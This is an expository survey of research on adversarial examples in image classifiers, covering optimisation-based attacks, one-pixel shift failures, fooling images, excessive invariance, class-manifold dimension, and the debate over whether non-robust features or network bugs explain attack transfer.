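Szegedy and colleagues wrote the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem. Given a picture x with m pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l chosen in advance, they looked for the change r that solves

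$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m,$$

where f is the classifier. The last condition keeps the result a valid picture. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so the team minimised a weighted sum instead:

$$c\,|r| + \text{loss}(x+r,\,l)$$

The first term penalises large changes, and the second penalises pictures that the network does not label l. The team ran a standard numerical optimiser with different weights c to search for the smallest change that produced the label. This attack sets no fixed limit on the size of the change, so its result is the length of the change it finds rather than an error rate.

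"Intriguing properties of neural networks" measured the size of each adversarial change as the root mean square change per pixel value. For AlexNet, the average over 64 photographs was 0.006508, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image file. In a picture with 150,528 values, that is a Euclidean distance of about 2.5, or roughly 2% of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. The attack also worked on a car detector built on a network that had learned its features from unlabelled YouTube images, so training on class labels is probably not the only source of the instability.

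The clearest demonstration used handwritten digits from MNIST. Targeted changes with a standard deviation of 0.063 reduced the accuracy of a small network with two hidden layers to 0%. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large, made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% were still classified correctly. With random noise of 0.1, which is larger than the targeted changes, the same network made no errors on the digits it had been trained on.

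The team then tested whether pictures made to fool one network also fool others. They split the MNIST training images in half and trained networks A and B, which have different layer sizes, on the first half. Network C has the same layer sizes as A but was trained on the second half. The table shows each network's error on altered test digits.

| Test digits | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
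|---|---|---|---|
| Altered to fool A (size about 0.06) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same changes enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Altered to fool C (size about 0.06) | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| The same changes enlarged to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise of 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

When digits are altered just enough to fool network A, network C misclassifies 5.9% of them. Enlarging the changes by less than a factor of two raises C's error to 43%, while random noise of that size has almost no effect. The direction of the changes therefore transfers between networks better than the minimally altered images do, perhaps because separately trained networks rely on some of the same non-robust features.

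A second comparison used six classifiers trained on all the digits, and some of the apparent transfer between them was ordinary error. One linear classifier misclassified 11.7% of the digits altered to fool another linear classifier, but it also misclassified 10% of the unaltered training digits.

### Shifts of one pixel

Networks can also fail on small image changes that nobody designed to fool them. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) used 1,000 random ImageNet photographs to test six pretrained networks on pairs of pictures that differ by one pixel in position or size. In one test, they cut a random square out of each photograph and resized it to fit the network, then did the same with the square moved diagonally by one pixel. In another, they shrank each photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels long,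 placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel.

For three common network designs, the top answer changed on 5 to 14% of the cropped squares and on 11 to 29% of the shrunken photographs. Azulay and Weiss could not see the difference between the two pictures in a pair. They applied the same shift to every photograph and did not search for a harmful one.

This is a failure of perceptual continuity more than of local stability, because shifting a detailed picture by one pixel, as with the striped grid, can change its pixel values by far more than the usual perturbation limits allow.

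The result is surprising because convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position, so when the picture moves, the responses should move with it. A network that adds up the responses over all positions should then get the same total. But most networks save computation by keeping only every second response at several layers. Suppose a unit responds only when a dog's ear is exactly centred on it, and the network keeps only the responses at even positions. The ear then adds to the total only when it falls on an even position. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks, these steps together keep only one response in 60 along each direction. The architecture therefore guarantees an unchanged answer only for shifts by a multiple of 60 pixels in each direction, which is one shift in 3,600.

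The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur a signal before discarding part of it. This works for linear systems. A single spike, blurred and then sampled at every second position, becomes (0, 4, 4, 0), and the same spike moved by one place becomes (1, 6, 1, 0). Both add up to 8. But a neural network then applies a nonlinear step. If the next unit outputs zero for values below 5, the first signal disappears, while the 6 in the second remains. Azulay and Weiss tested networks that other researchers had retrained with blurring, and a shift of one pixel still changed the answer on about 15% of the shrunken photographs.

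Training should also have taught the networks to ignore shifts, because engineers train them on randomly placed crops, so a network is as likely to receive a picture as a copy shifted by one pixel. To find out why this was not enough, Azulay and Weiss measured how closely each test photograph resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. The failure rate was close to zero for the most typical photographs but approached 30% for the least typical, even when the photographs were cropped as they had been in training. ImageNet's photographers mostly centre their subjects, and nearly all the Tibetan terriers, for example, are close-ups of the face. The networks had learned to ignore shifts only in pictures that resembled their training photographs.

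That fits Shalizi's view that training enforces consistency only where there are examples. It also distinguishes these failures from adversarial ones, which an attacker can find right next to the most typical photographs. The first kind is partly due to how the networks are designed. On the small pictures of CIFAR-10, a network that never discards responses was unaffected by shifts and about as accurate as one that does, at roughly 80%. This design is impractical for larger pictures because of the extra computation.

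### Confident answers to unrecognisable pictures

A classifier can also fail by giving the same answer to too wide a range of pictures. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made the unrecognisable pictures that Shalizi compared with the 2013 result. Their evolutionary algorithm keeps the highest-scoring picture found so far for each class. At each step it copies one of these pictures at random, mutates the copy, and replaces the stored picture for any class in which the copy scores higher.

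"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" evolved two kinds of picture to make image classifiers give confident labels. In the first, every pixel mutates separately, which gives static. In the second, a small evolving formula computes each pixel's colour from its position, which gives regular patterns. For every digit, both methods soon produced pictures that a digit classifier with less than 1% error labelled as that digit with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes was 21.59%, though 45 classes had passed 99%. With regular patterns, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, similar to AlexNet's confidence on real photographs.

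AlexNet has no "none of these" output, but it could have spread its confidence over many classes. Nguyen and colleagues had thought that possible, and had hoped the pictures would be recognisable.

The patterns have some features of the objects they are classified as. The "baseball" pattern has red stitching on white, and the "starfish" pattern has orange against blue. Many patterns repeat a single element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that networks learn small and medium-sized features more than the overall structure of objects. The inference is plausible but indirect. The algorithm selects images only by their score, so it finds features that are sufficient for a high score, and a network may use much more than those features when it classifies a photograph.

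Adding the fooling pictures to the training set as an extra class gave mixed results. Fifteen rounds of this did not protect the digit classifier. One round cut the ImageNet network's median confidence in new fooling pictures from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of formula into the extra class. It had learned to detect a style of drawing rather than what objects look like.

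### Different pictures, identical answers

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, gave this fault a definition. Let o(x) be the class that a person sees in picture x, and G(x) the network's output. A pair of pictures x and x* shows excessive invariance if

$$G(x) = G(x^*) \quad \text{but} \quad o(x) \ne o(x^*).$$

The network built to find such pairs discards no information, so it can run backwards. It turns a picture of d values into d outputs. For ImageNet, the first 1,000 outputs are the class scores, and the rest do not affect the predicted class. Its error on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to that of standard networks of the time.

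The team took the class scores from one photograph and all the other outputs from a second photograph, and ran the network backwards on the combination. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. They got nearly the same result on ResNet-152, a standard network that cannot be run backwards, by using gradient descent to match the scores.

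The network must lose some information, since 1,000 scores cannot determine 150,528 pixel values. A person who answers "dog" has also ignored most of the picture. The result is striking because the discarded information includes the object itself.

It is less clear that this is a new weakness. The picture looks like the second photograph, but the network gives it the class of the first, so it is also an adversarial example for the second photograph. Jacobsen and colleagues make this point themselves. Without a limit on how far a picture may be from the original, the same picture can count as evidence of excessive sensitivity or excessive invariance, depending on which original it is compared with.

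One proposed explanation for why networks ignore some useful cues is the usual training loss. A network lowers this loss by putting enough information into the class scores to predict the label. Once a few cues achieve that, using the others doesn't lower the loss further. The proposed remedy adds a second classifier, which learns to predict the label from the unused outputs, and trains the main network to make those predictions inaccurate. The label information then has to go into the class scores.

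Training a network to ignore image changes within a set distance can make it less oversensitive but more likely to miss changes that matter to people. For example, it may still answer 7 after someone erases the bar and people see a 1. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained this way are more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, asked human labellers and found small changes that alter the class people see but not the answers of leading robust models. Some of those models came with a correct mathematical proof that their answers would not change within that distance, although people's answers did.

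*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual adversarial attack. The method starts with a correctly classified photograph and uses gradient descent to alter it, keeping the network confident in the correct class while holding the picture at least a set Euclidean distance from the original. On CIFAR-10, a standard network still assigned every picture to its original class, with confidence near 100%, at distances of up to 16. At a distance of 16, many of the pictures looked like coloured static.

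Borji's main evidence that people could not name these pictures comes from substitutes for human viewers. A second, separately trained network named 48.5% of them correctly, but only 14.5% of photographs with the same amount of random noise, so by this measure the altered pictures preserve more of the object than random noise does. In a pilot with five human participants, accuracy fell from 85% on the original photographs to 8% on the most altered ones. Random noise of the same size reduced it to 5%, and the sample was too small to distinguish the two. The pilot therefore confirms that the network stays confident on pictures that people usually cannot name, but it does not show that people fail because of the attack's structure rather than its size.

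An adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy kept its answers under this attack just as reliably as the undefended one. Borji concludes that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated. But the comparison measures only whether the label stays the same after a large change, which isn't necessarily a mistake, since a person would also still say "dog" if someone replaced the whole background. The result counts against the adversarially trained network only if people can't recognise the object in its altered pictures either.

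### How many dimensions a class fills

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, link the two faults geometrically. They argue that if a network classifies a huge variety of meaningless pictures as "cat", some of those pictures will lie close to any photograph of a dog, so the dog photograph will have an adversarial example.

They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all pictures that it assigns to c with high confidence:

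$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c\mid x) > 0.9\}$$

For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072. To sample from the set, they started with an image whose pixel values were all random. They moved it in the direction that raises the probability of class c, reset any values that left the range from 0 to 1, and repeated until the probability passed 0.9. They did this up to a million times per class.

They then measured how many directions the samples spread over. The variation in a cloud of points can be split into D perpendicular directions with variances λ₁ to λ_D, and the participation ratio is

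$$d_{PR} = \frac{(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_D)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\dots+\lambda_D^2}.$$

The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and D if it is spread equally over all D directions. For three directions with variances 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18, or 2.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for a standard network with 94.78% accuracy and no robust accuracy, and about 10 for the real photographs in a class. A second measure, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, the figures were more than 130,000 out of 150,528 dimensions for a standard network and about 20 for photographs. Since volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, the team concludes that networks accept exponentially more pictures as cats than people do.

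To connect dimension with attacks, they worked out a simplified case in which the class is an ellipsoid with d dimensions placed at random in the space of pictures. The expected squared distance from a random picture to it is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big(0,\ \sqrt{d/6}-R\Big)^2,$$

where R is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. As d rises from a handful to 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50. For comparison, two random pictures have a squared distance of 512. The fall is large, but a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, and the usual budget for CIFAR-10 allows a Euclidean distance of at most 1.7. The simplified case gives the direction of the effect and leaves most of its size unexplained.

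The team also tested CLIP, a model that learned from captioned images to place pictures and texts in a common space, where a picture lies close to a text that describes it. For phrases such as "a photo of a bedroom", the participation ratio was above 135,000. The team could not distinguish this from the ratio for a string of random letters, and all the samples looked like noise. The ratio therefore reflects CLIP and the sampling method rather than anything about bedrooms. The samples also had to reach a similarity of 0.6 to the text, whereas real photographs typically score about 0.3 against simple descriptions, so the set leaves out most ordinary photographs of the thing described.

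They also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. In more robust networks, the classes had lower dimensions, and the sampling process had to move the noise farther to reach them. For the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250, still about 25 times the figure for photographs. Most samples from these networks still looked like noise, but a few from the classes with the lowest dimensions were recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

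### What the dimension measures

The argument compares the pictures a network accepts with existing photographs, which it uses to stand in for the pictures people would accept. People would accept many pictures outside that collection, since they can recognise a cat in a grainy photograph, a sketch or a picture with every pixel slightly changed. If human vision is locally stable, as the argument's first premise assumes, then the set of pictures people call cats contains a small ball around each cat photograph. This ball extends in all 3,072 directions, so in the strict sense the human set has as many dimensions as the network's.

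This objection applies less to the participation ratio than to the strict dimension. Suppose the pixel values in a class have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the ratio is 10. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.09 to every value raises the ratio only to about 13. Borji's five participants could still name about half of the small photographs with that much noise. Noisy photographs alone therefore don't close the gap, although nobody has measured the ratio for all the images people would accept.

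Starting from noise is a more serious problem. The starting pictures are spread evenly over all directions before the network influences them, and if a very short move is enough to reach 90% confidence, the samples keep that spread. A million pictures of pure noise would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063, and the standard network's was about 3,060. If the team had started from photographs and moved them equally little, the samples would have kept the spread of photographs, and the same network would probably have scored close to 10.

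On this reading, the figure of 3,060 mostly reflects how close almost any picture of noise is to one the network classifies as a "cat". That closeness is remarkable, but it concerns distance rather than dimension. This reading also weakens the evidence that low dimension goes with large distance, because both numbers come from the same runs and the network can reshape the noise more over a longer move. The ratio doesn't measure volume either. If every sample moved halfway towards the average picture, the ratio would stay the same while the volume shrank by a factor of 2 to the power of 3,072.

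The appendices partly address this. In one, Salvatore and colleagues repeat the distance measurement for the class "truck", starting from photographs of other classes instead of noise. The distances are slightly shorter but vary between networks in the same way, so the closeness is not an artefact of starting from noise. This check covers only distances, not dimensions. In another appendix, they acknowledge that the sampling method tends to push pixel values to extremes. They also compare the main directions of variation in the samples with those in photographs, and find little more overlap than expected by chance, even for the most robust networks.

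A process that started from noise and followed only the network's own gradient produced pictures that people can recognise as horses and dogs, but only with robust networks. This result does not depend on any measure of dimension. Comparing existing networks cannot establish whether low dimension causes robustness or adversarial training produces both.

### Robust accuracy on a public leaderboard

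The robustness figures for the 18 networks come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, the attacks may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate their results with four networks chosen to span a range, so their scores don't indicate the best on the leaderboard. The standard network scores 0%, two from 2020 score 43.21% and 60.04%, and one from 2023 scores 71.07%.

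The network that scored 43.21% is a reason not to treat such scores as a measure of likeness to people. Its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 across classes, and none of its samples were recognisable. The 2023 network produced some of the recognisable animals, but it still gets 29% of the test pictures wrong under attack, including those it misclassifies without one. Christiano would have expected the rise from 43% to 71% in three years. Four selected networks cannot show whether the scores will keep rising or level off as Yudkowsky predicted.

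## Experiments on predictive features that people do not see

Robust accuracy does not show which patterns successful attacks change. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that attacks often change patterns that do predict the class. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns any pattern that raises it, including patterns too faint for people to see. If this is right, such patterns partly explain both a network's errors on slightly altered photographs and its accuracy on new ones. The case for a deep difference between networks and people depends on this link.

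### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if its expected product with the label is positive:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the expected product stays positive after an attacker has made the worst change r that the budget allows:

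$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+r)\Big] > 0$$

Suppose each picture consists of two values. The first, a bold outline, is +1 or −1 and has the same sign as the label in 90% of pictures. The second, a faint texture, is +0.02 or −0.02 and has the same sign as the label in 98% of pictures. After rescaling both to ±1, the outline has a usefulness of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 and the texture 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. An attacker who can change each original value by 0.03 lowers the outline's usefulness by 0.03, to 0.77, and the texture's by 0.03/0.02 = 1.5, to −0.54. On ordinary pictures, a classifier that uses only the texture is right 98% of the time and one that uses only the outline is right 90% of the time, so training for accuracy alone favours the texture. Under attack, the texture classifier is always wrong, while the outline classifier is still right 90% of the time.

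Ilyas and colleagues also calculated how adversarial training shifts this preference when the two classes are bell-shaped clouds of points with opposite means. If the values are independent, an ordinary classifier weights each value by its mean divided by its variance. A bold value with mean 1 and variance 1 gets a weight of 1, and a faint one with mean 0.1 and variance 0.001 gets a weight of 100. Adversarial training leaves the means alone but makes the classifier act as if each variance σ² were larger:

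$$\sigma_r^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

Here 1/λ grows with the budget. At 1/λ = 0.1, the variances become about 1.19 and 0.11 and the weights become 0.84 and 0.91, so the faint value loses nearly all its advantage.

Results on such Gaussian data may not hold for photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that on a simple task of this kind, a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy after an arbitrarily strong attacker has altered its training data, even if almost every training point then looks mislabelled. This does not happen with CIFAR-10, so the case for non-robust features in photographs depends on experiments with photographs.

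### A training set built from a robust network

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They showed an adversarially trained network a training picture, of a dog for example, and recorded the activity of its last internal layer, from which it computes the class scores. They then picked another training picture without regard to its class and changed its pixels by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activity. They added the changed picture to a new training set with the label "dog". Since the starting picture had no connection with that label, patterns that this network ignores should not predict the labels in the new set.

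A new network trained in the ordinary way on this set classified the original test pictures well and resisted attacks far better than usual. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built a second set in the same way from an ordinary network. Training on that set gave good accuracy but almost no robustness. Both results held when the new network had a different architecture, so it is unlikely that the pictures simply encode the first network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that robustness depends on the dataset as well as the training method.

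Later tests have weakened this result. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The network trained on the robust set had 2.0% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, used AutoAttack with half that limit and measured 3.52% for a similar set. Removing features from the data therefore gives little protection against attacks of the usual size.

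Crawford and colleagues argue that the supposedly robust set still contains non-robust features. This is possible because Ilyas and colleagues, in constructing the set, could match the features that the robust network uses but had to assume that gradient descent left all the others unchanged.

### A training set with labels that look wrong

In the more surprising experiment, the team made adversarial changes to every training picture so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled the picture with that class. To a person, the new set would look like ordinary pictures with incorrect labels. The team trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

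In one version, the wrong label was chosen at random. In the other, all images of a class received the same wrong label, so every cat, for example, was labelled "dog".

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test pictures | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

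The fixed labels give the stronger evidence, although the accuracies are lower. A network that learned the visible shapes in that set would label every cat in the test set a dog and score close to 0%. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the attack's faint changes, and those changes must resemble something in real photographs of dogs.

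Visible features can still leak into the set with random labels. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. Random labels are unrelated to the feature at first, but the attack moves it 0.1 towards the assigned class, and a network can learn from that consistent shift. Fixed labels prevent this, because a cat labelled "dog" still has a value of at least 0.9, and a network that learned from the feature would mistake cats for dogs.

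Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the leak with ten simple features that are provably robust. A linear classifier trained on the random-label set with only these features classified 23.5% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. The total for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, so the leak is a larger share than Goh's comparison with 88% implies, because 88% is the Restricted ImageNet figure in the table above. The 23.5% is a lower bound, since more complex robust features might leak more. On the fixed-label set, the same classifier scored 6.81%, worse than guessing, so Goh found no leak there and accepted that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy.

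Eric Wallace raised a different objection, that the new network might only be copying the old one. The first network learned from correct labels, and attacks computed from it could pass on what it had learned. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues largely agreed. They replied that this copying works across architectures, so what passes between the networks must be features, and that features of no use on real photographs could not have produced good test accuracy. The reply seems right, though it doesn't settle how much of each feature comes from the photographs and how much from the network that extracted it.

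In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five collections of small medical images. The new networks beat guessing on all five. Their accuracy was 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. Because the labels were random, Goh's leak may account for part of these results.

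Mouton and colleagues also tested networks on images with blur, noise, altered contrast and compression. Adversarially trained networks did better than ordinary ones on four of the five collections, all except the X-rays. On the tissue slides, an ordinary network scored 24.89% and an adversarially trained one 45.78%. On the retinal scans, the scores were 27.72% and 60.90%. The adversarially trained networks were less accurate on clean images. These results are some evidence that relying on non-robust features affects more than a network's response to attacks, but the evidence is indirect because adversarial training also changes other things about a network.

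### Why attacks transfer

Non-robust features offer a simple explanation of why attacks transfer between networks, as they did in the 2013 tests on digits. If a faint pattern predicts "dog" throughout a dataset, separately trained networks will tend to learn it, so an attack that adds the pattern will affect them all.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-label set, which they had made by attacking a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from the set, as measured on ordinary test pictures, were also fooled more often by attacks on the ResNet-50. Five architectures is a small sample, but the hypothesis had predicted this pattern.

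Shared features could explain why attacks transfer between models even if people can see those features. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks made on adversarially trained networks transfer especially well, and attributes this to the networks relying on object-level features that many other models also use. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also finds that attacks transfer consistently between adversarially trained classifiers, even those with different architectures.

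The same paper found only weak transfer among ordinary classifiers, which fits poorly with the original account. If all ordinary networks learned the same non-robust features, attacks should transfer easily between them. Together, the studies suggest that ordinary networks share fewer of these features than the 2019 experiments alone would indicate, though they do not directly contradict each other because they use different networks and measures.

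### Attacks that carry no useful feature

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to build attacks that do not use shared features at all. An ordinary targeted attack on a network f lowers the loss for the wrong class. Nakkiran trained ten more networks f₁ to f₁₀ of the same design and added a term that keeps them right:

$$L(f, x, y_{\text{wrong}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y_{\text{true}})$$

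The attack therefore searches for a change that fools f without affecting the other ten. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-label experiment with the altered pictures. The last two columns of the table show how often a new network trained on them gave ordinary test pictures their true class and how often the shifted one.

| Attack and budget | Fools f | Fools a new network | True class after training on the altered set | Shifted class after training on the altered set |
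|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 8/255 per value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, 8/255 per value | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, Euclidean 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's attacks fool the network they target, f, almost every time, but they rarely fool other networks. A network trained on the attacked pictures learns only to match the visible shapes with their wrong labels. So f has weak spots near the same pictures that other networks mostly don't share, and Nakkiran calls these bugs.

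Engstrom and colleagues answered that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so a network with every bug fixed would still be open to attack. They also pointed out that the new attacks do not transfer between networks and that training on them does not help a network classify ordinary images, as their account of transfer predicts. Both points are correct, but they added that networks trained on their own fixed-label set followed the hidden features more than the visible ones. In Nakkiran's replication with ordinary attacks, networks did so under the Euclidean budget (33.2% against 27.3%) but not under the per-value budget (23.7% against 40.4%), so the preference depends on the details of the attack.

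Nakkiran also built a task with no intrinsically fragile pattern. Every picture is either nearly white or nearly black, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule based on brightness withstands very large changes to the pictures. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel value then changed the network's answer on almost every test picture. The network was still robust after a single pass through the data, but became unstable as it memorised the wrong labels, which is the kind of effect that Bubeck and Sellke's theorem describes.

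The formal definition does not distinguish the two kinds of error. Nakkiran notes that for any robust feature, there is a non-robust one that has the same value on every natural picture and differs only on inputs that lie between natural pictures. So by the definition, every dataset, including the black and white squares, has non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem and say that their experiments show more than their definition does.

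Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind of error is. They trained four copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. They then measured how much the attack changed the copies' average output, and divided this by the typical difference in output between ordinary pictures of the original and new classes. A value near 1 means that the copies also treat the altered picture as the new class, and a value near 0 means that the attack exploits a bug in one network. On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of the weakest successful attacks exploited bugs, while stronger attacks mostly changed shared features. Adversarially trained networks were good at resisting attacks that exploit bugs, and were fooled mainly when the allowed change was large enough to alter the shared features, around 32/255.

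A second check supports the distinction. When Crawford and colleagues slightly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the altered pictures, those made by ordinary attacks kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of those made by Nakkiran's method returned to their original class. A pattern that survives such changes is more like a feature than one that does not. However, the copies all have the same design, so they would share any weakness it caused, and the measure would count that weakness as a feature of the data.

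### Other training methods and other explanations

Li and colleagues tested whether non-robust features help networks that use self-supervised learning, which means learning from pictures without labels. They made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 using Ilyas and colleagues' method, then trained networks to match two altered copies of the same picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. They then trained a linear classifier to name each picture's class from the network's internal activity.

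Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy on the original pictures. The lowest ratio across the three methods and ordinary training was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust set. Attacks transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method, and compare them to a meaningless mark planted in the training pictures.

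The comparison goes too far in one respect, because a planted mark is absent from ordinary test photographs and a network that relied on it would gain nothing there. The networks in the mislabelled-data experiments did classify ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues claimed only that the features predict labels, and Li's results do not contradict that claim. But a feature that matters under one training method and hardly at all under others is unlikely to be one that any good visual system would learn.

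Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in how networks store features. A layer with 20 units can represent 100 features if only a few of them occur in any one picture, because it can give each feature its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. This is called superposition. The directions overlap slightly, which rarely matters on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can make the overlaps add up. If 50 other features each overlap with "dog" by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.2 raises "dog" by 1.

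In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that tighter packing generally made a network easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced the packing. They had no direct measure of packing in a real image classifier, so they trained a second network to reconstruct the activity of a ResNet18 from a few features at a time. The reconstruction was more accurate when the ResNet18 was more robust, which they take as a sign of less superposition. The non-robust-feature account predicts the same result, because a network that has dropped its non-robust features has fewer features to pack, so the result doesn't favour either account.

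Superposition could also explain the result with mislabelled data, if an attack's faint changes are mixtures of useful features that a new network can learn. This explanation would hold across architectures only if separately trained networks pack their features in similar ways.

### Fine detail

Many non-robust patterns look like static, which suggests they consist of fine detail. Any picture is a sum of wavy stripe patterns, from broad ones that cover the whole frame (low frequencies) to stripes a pixel or two wide (high frequencies). A filter can remove either end of the range. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) suggests that people may miss non-robust features because their eyes are not sharp enough, or because they cannot take in "high-frequency features" spread across a whole picture.

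Networks can use fine detail that people barely see. Engstrom and colleagues discuss a demonstration that networks can learn to classify from only the high-frequency part of their training pictures, which holds the fine detail. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split test pictures into a coarse part, which people find almost identical to the original, and a fine part, which looks nearly empty. For some pictures, a trained network classified the fine part correctly and the coarse part incorrectly. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs reduced to fine detail that is nearly invisible to people. The networks still classified more than half of them correctly.

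Fine detail and non-robustness are different properties. Suppose aeroplane photographs are bluer than others by 0.02 on average, because of the sky. An attack that can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, about 0.03, can reverse that difference, so blueness is a non-robust feature even though it is as coarse as a feature can be. Nakkiran uses a similar example, in which an attack that turns a dog into a plane may tint the whole picture blue. Black and white stripes one pixel wide are as fine as a feature can be, but changing each pixel value by 0.03 cannot erase them.

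Yin and colleagues' results fit this distinction. Adversarial training made networks more resistant to noise, which has much of its energy in fine detail, but less resistant to fog and low contrast, which mostly affect coarse structure. They also found that attacks can use lower frequencies as well as high ones. A defence that only blurs its input would therefore miss some attacks and discard detail that helps with ordinary photographs. Finding out which frequencies people rely on requires experiments on human vision.

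### Real patterns or artefacts

Buckner thinks that dividing patterns into useful signal and random noise leaves out a third possibility, artefacts, which instruments produce systematically when they interact with the world. Examples include lens flare and the way a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes. A listener who understands the cause can use the change in pitch to work out the train's speed, but a naive listener will wrongly conclude that the horn itself has changed.

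In one of Buckner's examples, from mathematics, a sum of smooth waves approximates a signal that jumps suddenly from one level to another, but overshoots just beside the jump. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump without removing it. The overshoot accurately predicts where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there. Non-robust features might similarly be reliable for predicting a label but misleading about what the object is like.

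These features might also be real properties that human eyes cannot detect. Many birds have four types of colour receptor where most people have three, and they see contrasts in plumage that people miss. Those contrasts are not artefacts. Buckner connects the problem to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. Every emerald examined so far fits "green", but also "grue", which means green before some future date or blue after it. People find "green" more natural, perhaps because evolution shaped their sense of similarity, and a network need not share that preference. The preference alone does not show that only the features people find natural are worth using.

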